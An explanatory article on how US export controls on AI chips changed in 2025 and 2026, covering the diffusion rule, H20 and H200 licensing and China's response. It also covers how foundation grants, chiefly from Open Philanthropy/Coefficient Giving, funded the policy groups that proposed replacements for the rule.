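# Foundation-funded compute policy groups after the 2025 reversal of US chip export policy

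## How US policy on AI chip exports changed in 2025 and 2026

Several US policy groups that work on artificial intelligence (AI) are largely or partly funded by foundations, above all by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. One of their main subjects is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and since 2022 the US government has restricted where companies may sell the best ones. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration dropped worldwide licensing rules that its predecessor had just issued. It then allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell some of its advanced products to China. Most of the foundation-funded groups had advised otherwise.

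### Why chips, and how the controls work

A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and researchers publish many of the methods for making one. Chips are harder to obtain. Nvidia designs most of the best ones and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, so a government can control the supply by controlling a few firms. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, dates the US effort to 2018 and gives two aims for it: to keep the US lead in chips and computing, and to slow China's progress, including in defense and intelligence. The second aim responds to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology also serves the armed forces.

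The first Trump administration mostly restricted exports to specific companies. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to buy certain American goods. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting exports to China as a whole, based on technical limits. Sellers now need a licence to ship any chip above a certain performance level to China, whoever the buyer is. BIS judges each application under a policy it announces in advance. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS normally grants the licence, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open and a "presumption of denial" is close to a ban. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology or software.

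Everything then hangs on how BIS measures "powerful enough", and its first attempt had a hole. The 2022 rule counted both a chip's processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, had slower links (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600) and were otherwise close to the banned originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed as a test, according to the National Law Review, and kept the requirement of a licence for all of China. It put a new measure at the center of the rule, total processing performance (TPP):

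TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

TPP includes bit length because a chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, so multiplying speed by bit length cancels most of the difference. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI data centers in 2023, is an example. *Chip Specifications*, a reference table from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and 989 × 16 = 15,824. BIS uses the higher figure, so the H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

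The strictest category of the 2023 rule covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, which stops a company from avoiding the rule by splitting one large processor into several small ones. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that later argued against sales to China, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the threshold, which is consistent with the 1,600 figure. The two chips have the same TPP because they use the same logic die, but the H200 has more and faster memory.

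The next gap in the export rules was memory speed. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market by cutting down the H100 to a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under the limits. The H20 kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference, or running a trained model. It has about a seventh of the H100's TPP, but its relative performance is considerably higher when serving a chatbot to millions of people.

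### The AI diffusion rule

There were also ways around the controls through other countries. A reseller in another country could send chips on to China, which officials call diversion. A Chinese company could also use chips without receiving them by renting computing power over a network from a data center in a country such as Malaysia, which is called remote access. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued a rule against both, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers to determine who would get one.

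The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could receive chips at home under a licence exception once they certified that they would not pass them on. The bottom group consisted of China, Russia, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Exports to this group still faced a presumption of denial.

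Nearly all other countries fell into a middle tier, and the rule's treatment of them was new. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gives each of these countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval for exports up to the allocation and refuse any beyond it. A country could have its allocation doubled if its government gave the United States security assurances.

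The allocation was less tight than it looks, because several routes ran around it:

- A single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, some 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- A data center company that passed a security review for one country could install up to 633 million TPP there in early 2025 and up to 5,064 million by 2027, or about 40,000 H100s rising to 320,000.
- Large cloud companies from the top tier could get one approval for the whole world outside the embargoed countries. In return they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

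The rule steered growth in the middle tier toward operators that BIS had vetted, most of them likely American. Its caps applied mainly to other operators.

The rule was also the first US export control to cover model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would refuse licences by default for companies from outside the top tier. Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of closed models weaker than the best published one, even above the threshold. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time someone released a stronger open model.

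Supporters expected the rule to determine where the most advanced AI would be developed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, spread American AI to the rest of the world and counter "serious circumvention". A quota also helps an enforcement agency with few inspectors abroad, because it limits how many chips smugglers can divert through any one country, even if nobody catches them.

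Opponents of the rule expected it to reduce American chip sales and offend friendly countries. The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, as well as Switzerland, Israel and India. Chip companies objected to paperwork on sales to countries that posed no evident threat, and warned that buyers who could not get American chips would eventually turn to Chinese ones. The Trump administration also opposed the rule, arguing that its requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

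Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS promised to formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It published neither for a year and a half. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026.

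None of this opened China to American chips. The presumption of denial for China was older than the diffusion rule and outlived it.

### From the H20 to the H200

The administration first tightened controls on China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip there, which in effect blocked sales that had not needed one before. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, considers this a move in the right direction because the H20's memory made it useful for running AI on a large scale.

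Three months later, in July, the administration reversed course and said it would grant licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. In August BIS approved both, on the unusual condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The decision came during talks with China over tariffs and rare earths. The government had just lifted a separate control, on chip design software, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Former officials objected that Washington was now trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue, which it had previously refused to do. The Congressional Research Service also raised a legal problem with the revenue share, pointing out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute forbids BIS from charging fees for export licences.

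Nvidia then sought to sell China a more powerful chip, the B30A, a proposed China version of its newer Blackwell generation. The administration considered the request in the autumn of 2025. The Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) described the B30A as half of the flagship B300 at half the price and more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which implies a TPP above 28,000. Trump refused to include it in that autumn's trade negotiations with China. This was the only time in 2025 that the administration considered a chip for sale to China and did not go on to allow it.

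On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that the government would take 25%. Like the H20, the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, but it is not a cut-down version. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Its TPP is between six and seven times that of the H20 and a bit more than half that of the B30A.

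The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law with a rule that it filed on 13 January 2026 and that took effect two days later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but the B30A exceeds the TPP limit. For case-by-case review, the memory limit closes the gap in earlier controls that had allowed exports of the H20.

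A seller that wants case-by-case review must certify that several conditions are met. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The total computing power sent to China in a given product may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product since its launch. If they had bought a million H200s, for example, China could have 500,000. The buyer must not be a military user, must describe the security of its site and must screen its own cloud customers. The seller must also give BIS a list of remote users from China and six other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States.

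The testing condition also allows the government to charge an import duty. H200s come from Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that on 14 January Trump proclaimed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, with performance limits close to those in the BIS rule. The government thus collects its 25% on import, whereas for the H20 it had planned to take a share of export sales, which comes much closer to violating the constitutional ban on export taxes. Shipping directly from Taiwan to China would avoid the duty, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for that route.

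Explaining the change in a BIS release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The fuller argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will continue to depend on Nvidia, and that a closed market benefits Huawei. Critics answer that China pursues self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, and that American chips fill the gap in the meantime.

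### What reached China

Beijing's behavior has so far fitted the critics' premise better, though it has also kept most of the chips out of China. After Washington cleared the H20, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. When Washington offered the H200, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The same analysis cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Self-reliance may not be Beijing's only motive. The Congressional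 Research Service suggested in 2025, three months before Washington offered the H200, that Beijing might be using its complaints about the H20 to obtain a better chip.

The Institute for Progress wrote in October 2025 that the US government had approved exports of Nvidia's H20 chip only in limited quantities. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, which amounts to a few thousand chips.

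Sales of the H200 started just as slowly. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had sold none to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By July more Chinese companies held licences, but Li (2026) still called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. The US allowed up to 100,000 per company but required most of them to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

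The most recent count comes from Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved sales of up to 100,000 chips each to ten Chinese companies, or at most a million in total. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so mainland deliveries were in the tens of thousands. Around 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips were already in China.

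Nvidia's accounts do not closely match this. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 apiece, that is 80,000 chips. The Hong Kong stock would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia must have recorded most of it in another quarter or not yet recorded it as a sale. Kress added, without explaining why, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume.

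The US had licensed far more H200s for export than China allowed in. The policy groups can therefore claim little credit for the small number of H200s in mainland data centers, even though they wanted that outcome.

The word "reversal" covers two separate decisions. When the administration ended the diffusion rule, it gave up worldwide quotas that mostly affected countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. When it licensed the H20 and the H200, it permitted sales to China, the country the controls had targeted from the start. It could have done either without the other. A group could welcome the end of the quotas, thinking them clumsy and insulting to allies, and still regard the H200 licences as a serious mistake. Another could defend the quotas as the best protection against smuggling but have little objection to the H20 licences. "Against what the groups advised" can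 therefore mean different things for different groups. In November 2026 the administration tightened its controls again, with a rule on remote access that BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

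## Which groups had foundation money, and on what terms

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna fund much of the policy work on AI chips. They give mainly through a foundation, Good Ventures, which had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its tax return for the year to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation*, lists no employees paid more than $50,000. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that instead of hiring foundation staff, the couple set up a research project with the charity evaluator GiveWell and meant other donors to use its findings too. The project became Open Philanthropy and later Coefficient Giving. Many of its early employees sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Trump administration officials have attacked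 the movement.

Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### The grants

Few of the recipients work only on chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy comes closest, with compute governance as one of its three main subjects. The Institute for Progress also covers immigration and how governments fund science. RAND is a large research organisation, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices.

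Most of the figures below come from the funders' own descriptions, such as *Institute for Progress* (Open Philanthropy) and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (Good Ventures). "AI risk" means the programme Open Philanthropy called "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Length | Purpose and programme area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | April 2025 | 2 years | General support; AI risk |
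| Institute for Progress | $2,215,000 | October 2021 | 18 months | Policy research; innovation policy |
| Institute for Progress | $9,341,660 in three grants | From 2023 | 3 years | General support; innovation policy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | March 2025 | – | Chip export enforcement |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 | June 2023 | – | Policy research and advocacy; AI risk |
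| Foundation for American Innovation | $423,500 | July 2024 | – | Exit grant; AI risk |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 | By February 2025 | 2 years | General support; AI risk |
| Epoch AI | $4,132,488 | February 2025 | 2 years | General support; AI risk |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $50,532 | September 2022 | – | Compute strategy workshop; AI risk |
| Georgetown University | $17.89 million | Year to June 2023 | – | CSET |
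| RAND | $10.5 million | Year to June 2023 | – | General support |
| RAND | $10,000,000 | September 2025 | – | AI evaluation and testing; AI risk |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.84 million | Year to June 2023 | – | General support |

The three amounts for the year to June 2023 are payments, and each may be one instalment of a longer grant. They come from tax data in GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which labels them 2024 but lists total assets that match the 2023 return. The figures for Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the later RAND grant come from Longterm Wiki's database pages *Epoch AI*, *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2026) and *RAND* (2026), which reproduce the funder's records.

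Only two of these grants, one for export enforcement and one for the workshop, have chips or compute as their stated purpose. They total $291,129, less than 0.5% of the roughly $82 million in the table. The rest funded organisations as a whole or work on related subjects, and how much of it paid for chip policy is unknown.

The Institute for Progress published some of the most detailed arguments against selling Nvidia's better chips to China, but Open Philanthropy made all of these grants to it under innovation policy rather than AI. In 2021, when the institute was new, the funder wanted research and advocacy on subjects such as immigration and science. Open Philanthropy then switched to general support, which left the institute free to take up chips. A search of the funder's AI grants would therefore miss one of the main participants in the campaign against the B30A.

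Other donors also fund AI policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, which advise donors and run funds for AI safety. None specialises in chips. According to Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving*, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison contributes to Coefficient's Abundance and Growth Fund, which builds on the old innovation policy programme and plans to spend $120 million over three years.

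### Who had the money during the reversal

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received its two-year grant in April 2025, a month before BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The grant runs to about April 2027, so it covers the H20 and H200 decisions as well as the tightening of November 2026. Epoch AI's grant covers nearly the same period. The Institute for Progress was in the second or third year of its funding when Nvidia sought permission to sell the B30A. The Center for Responsible Innovation had its two-year grant by February 2025 and probably kept it through most of that year.

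The Institute for Security and Technology announced its chip export control project on 28 May 2025, fifteen days after the government abandoned the diffusion rule. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) describes a plan to find out why companies fail to comply with chip controls and to design an enforcement program involving several government agencies. Such work is useful whichever chips the government restricts. In August 2026 the institute's project page, *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, still listed Coefficient Giving as a supporter.

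By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had lost Open Philanthropy as a funder before the reversal. Open Philanthropy first supported its AI work in 2023, and in July 2024 gave it an "exit grant" for operational support. Such a grant gives an organisation time to replace the money. Open Philanthropy described another exit grant, to an education charity called FABRIC, as about one year of operating funds. If the think tank's grant covered a similar period, it would have run out around the summer of 2025, as the administration was clearing the H20 for China.

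Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit, but the preferences of its main donor, Good Ventures, may have played a part. Around the time of the 2024 election, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, wrote on an online forum as lukeprog that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors instead. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for it and that good projects were scarcer than money. Some readers were unconvinced, since other donors turned down many of the grants Open Philanthropy referred to them, and a founder who expected to struggle for money might never start. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider more right-of-center work, case by case.

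The timing was awkward because Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress, and the largest funder in the field was reluctant to support some of the groups Republicans were most likely to listen to. Muehlhauser pointed out, however, that many Good Ventures grantees, including Horizon's fellows, dealt with Republicans regularly.

RAND and CSET are harder to classify. RAND received $10 million in September 2025, after the administration had approved H20 exports, but the money was for testing AI systems. The payment to Georgetown, where CSET is based, came about two years before the reversal, so it does not show whether CSET still had the funder's money in 2025.

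Coefficient remained interested in compute policy after the reversal. Its call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026, days after the H200 rule took effect, and offered general support as well as research money. Granted AI, a grant listing service, includes compute governance among the call's subjects. In July 2026 Coefficient hired Caleb Watney to run its US AI policy work and oversee the Abundance and Growth Fund. Watney was co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress, where he had managed the work on AI. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Coefficient Giving praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. The praise is good evidence that Coefficient wanted more work of the same kind, but weak evidence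 of the institute's influence, because the institute was its grantee.

### What the terms allow

General support pays for an organisation as a whole, so its managers decide what to work on and can change their minds. This matters in chip policy, where the issue before the government changed within one year from quotas for middle-tier countries to the H20, then the B30A and then the H200. A think tank with general support could switch to each new issue without asking permission. A project grant, like the one for export enforcement, commits the recipient to the subject it proposed.

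A two- or three-year grant also protects a group through a bad year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did not have to show its funder a victory in 2025 to pay salaries in 2026. The funder has the most influence at renewal, and a group that depends on one donor hardly needs to be told what that donor values. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, acknowledged a version of this problem in the 2025 letter. He wanted to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's strategy, and he thought grantees often knew their field better than the funder did. General support is consistent with that view, but the funder still chooses whom to support.

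Tax law sets further limits. An American charity with 501(c)(3) status may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. The rules for a private foundation such as Good Ventures are stricter. It owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying, so it cannot earmark a grant for that purpose, but it may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying out of its overall budget. On its return for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation, but it could still have supported charities that did.

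Lobbying in this sense means trying to influence legislation, and advising an agency about a regulation does not count. BIS made nearly all the chip decisions of 2025 and 2026 by rule, licence or announcement, so the limits on lobbying did not restrict how much a charity could argue its case to BIS. They do apply when a charity asks a senator to vote for a chip provision in the defense authorization bill.

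A group can deal with the limits by having two organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its sister, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a charity that does policy research and runs educational programs. The Center received Open Philanthropy's $3 million. According to the Center's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, the two are separate legal entities that may share resources under a formal agreement, and each uses donations only for its own activities.

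The lobbying group's revenue rose from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*, and in October 2024 the group reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses (Americans for Responsible Innovation 2024). On paper, Open Philanthropy's grant paid for none of that. In practice the two groups are less separate, because lobbyists can use the charity's reports, and the money the charity raises for research saves the lobbying group from having to fund it. This arrangement is legal and common in Washington. Saying that this grant shows "Open Philanthropy funded Americans for Responsible Innovation" is therefore an understandable mistake.

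Muehlhauser explained in a forum post why a funder would accept all these constraints. He listed the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the concrete gains against AI risk, and credited such gains to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He was defending his own method of grantmaking, but that method matches the table, in which most of the money pays for organisations and their staff.

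### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so it is not publicly known whether Good Ventures holds the shares. The Good Ventures balance sheet for June 2023 gives only totals by asset type, such as $2.4 billion in corporate stock.

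The size of the stake is also uncertain. It was worth $500 million at the time of the transfer, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. Anthropic's valuation has since risen from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. If the $500 million estimate is right and the nonprofit has kept all its shares, the stake would now be worth about $2 billion or more.

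The holding matters here because Anthropic supports strict controls on chip exports to China and has worked on chip bills in Congress. It competes with Chinese developers for customers and needs many of the same chips, so the controls serve its business as well as any public purpose. The donors put money into Anthropic and also finance think tanks, some of which argue for controls that help the company, so it is easy to suspect a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025).

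Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient, has covered a broader version of the objection. It quotes a forum commenter's warning that critics could portray groups with such money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her complaint concerns calls to halt AI development, not chip controls. Still, if she is right, Coefficient's choice of grantees is biased even if its money never changes what they write.

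Coefficient rejects the charge. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, adding that Coefficient had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Muehlhauser posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, and corrected it when readers found that some of the people listed were not grantees. The donors point to the transfer, which means they no longer gain if the shares rise. The funder's interest in AI safety dates from 2015, before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why it entered the field.

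These replies address personal greed better than institutional interest. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, and its grantees may benefit, even if no individual gets richer. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* does little to address this because it covers employees, not donors. Employees must disclose relevant relationships and investments, and the legal team can require them to withdraw from a grant decision. Those rules are more useful for a case like Watney's, since staff who investigate grants must disclose former employers and the Institute for Progress's three-year funding ends in 2026.

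On chips, the case for a corrupting influence is circumstantial. Most of the grants left recipients free to choose their subjects, the Institute for Progress was not an AI grantee, and many people with no connection to Anthropic want to keep advanced chips out of China. But the couple could remove much of the suspicion by naming the nonprofit and the number of shares, which they have not yet done.

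### What the share listings may add

The sums in the table may soon look small beside donations from AI wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would add about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, 1% of the resulting $37 billion would roughly equal everything Good Ventures spent in 2024.

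Most of this will go to other causes, such as global health, and none of it has to go to chip policy. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Donors may also not fulfil their pledges, and the shares could lose value. Coefficient expects to handle some of the money and was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice its 2025 total. Berger told an audience in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, though he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

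More donors would make the policy groups less dependent on Good Ventures, which Coefficient has said it wants. They would also tie the groups' income more closely to the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. Export controls affect that value, so groups working on chip policy could influence their own funding.

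Groups will have to decide what counts as industry money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. The Center for Responsible Innovation and its sister lobbying group take no money from industry, but it is unclear whether a gift from an Anthropic engineer's charitable account counts as industry money.

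## What the groups proposed in place of the diffusion rule

When BIS dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement but did not describe it, which left room for outside proposals. Few of the foundation-funded groups tried hard to save the old rule, and several soon turned to enforcement, which any new rule would need.

### Reactions to the end of the rule

Americans for Responsible Innovation came closest to defending the diffusion rule. MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling the rule "an important step forward". Carson credited it with keeping American chips away from adversaries and their trading partners. That gives the rule too much credit, because most of it never took effect and it allowed most of those partners tens of thousands of chips. Carson asked the administration to stop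 chips from reaching adversaries, but he did not ask it to keep the rule. The group had been more concerned that spring with the H20 chip, and had applauded in April when the administration restricted it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)'s *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, a formal submission to the bureau (BIS), advised it on a "strong, streamlined successor" to the diffusion rule. IAPS was stricter on close allies than the Biden administration, whose rule set no national quota for them. It wanted every importing country to uphold American controls or face strict import limits. It also asked BIS to protect model weights stored abroad, because anyone who steals them gets the benefit of all the computing power used to produce the model.

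Other groups were already discussing enforcement instead. Six days after the BIS announcement, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quoted Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress on BIS's lack of a reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export. The Institute for Security and Technology announced its enforcement project that month without mentioning the diffusion rule. The RAND proposal that matters most for the later debate dates from August and concerns China rather than the quotas.

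Mild regret extended beyond AI groups. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, called the rule rigid in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), but thought it would probably have done a good deal to keep American technology from China.

The groups had practical reasons to move on from the diffusion rule. Administration officials disliked its country tiers but also talked about smuggling. AI Frontiers reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wanted a "trust but verify" approach to smuggling. A group with ideas for catching smugglers was therefore offering the White House something it had asked for, and did not have to argue about whether Poland should have a quota.

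### Designs for a new rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) compared the possible replacements a few days before the announcement. The article lists no funder, so it cannot count as a grantee's position.

The paper favored a revised tier system. Under it, the United States would have moved Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union into the top tier, given India a larger allocation and told other governments openly that they could earn promotion. It would also have let large American cloud companies decide how to spread their computing power among middle-tier countries, within an overall limit.

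Carnegie's authors wanted to lower the number of chips a company could buy each year without a licence from about 1,700 H100s to 300. A buyer could still get around the limit by setting up more companies, but collecting 10,000 chips in a year would take 34 shell companies instead of six. They also wanted to double the limit every year for three years to allow for better chips, which would raise it to 2,400, above the old limit.

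Any tiered system leaves some countries outside the top tier. Enlarging that tier offends fewer governments but gives those still excluded more reason to complain. Companies would also have kept much of the paperwork they disliked in the original rule, which a Carnegie paper admitted would have created plenty of work for lawyers.

Agreements between governments would have suited Trump's way of negotiating better than the diffusion rule. BIS would require a licence for chip exports to every country, and a government that wanted easier terms would offer something in return. United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* lists this arrangement, a blanket rule with bilateral opt-outs, as one of three likely paths. Analysts at Carnegie liked the idea for the Gulf states, which could get chips in exchange for ending their investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

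They objected to negotiating deals with every country at once. The Biden administration took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. Until a deal exists, each export needs its own licence, and four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to refuse it or add conditions. With thousands of applications, the United States might unintentionally stop exporting chips to friendly countries. It might also strike bad bargains, such as, in Carnegie's example, trading advanced chips for larger foreign purchases of American soybeans.

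Controlling only high-risk countries would take the least work. BIS would require licences for the arms-embargoed countries, the Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries it added in 2023, and newer smuggling centers such as Malaysia and Thailand. Other countries could buy freely. The Carnegie paper called this a reasonable short-term response, but smugglers can move to countries without controls. BIS had restricted the Gulf and Central Asia partly because chips were reaching China through them, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The paper's guess was that it would appear next in India, another part of Asia or Latin America.

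The administration was slow to accept this design. The Commerce Department drafted a rule on Malaysia and Thailand but shelved it, according to *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for both countries and for Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

Carnegie also considered two extremes. The administration could keep chips at home by refusing licences even to allies, but American companies need the allies' electricity and customers. Japan and the Netherlands might respond by selling China more chipmaking equipment, which would help it make its own chips. Or the administration could remove all restrictions outside the embargoed countries, which would please chip companies but leave the smuggling routes open.

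*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes setting restrictions by type of chip instead of by country, with lighter ones for chips that have built-in security features and heavier ones for chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to build the features. But BIS cannot safely relax its rules for a feature that nobody has tested at scale, and a company gains little from developing one until BIS relaxes them.

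### How smugglers get chips into China

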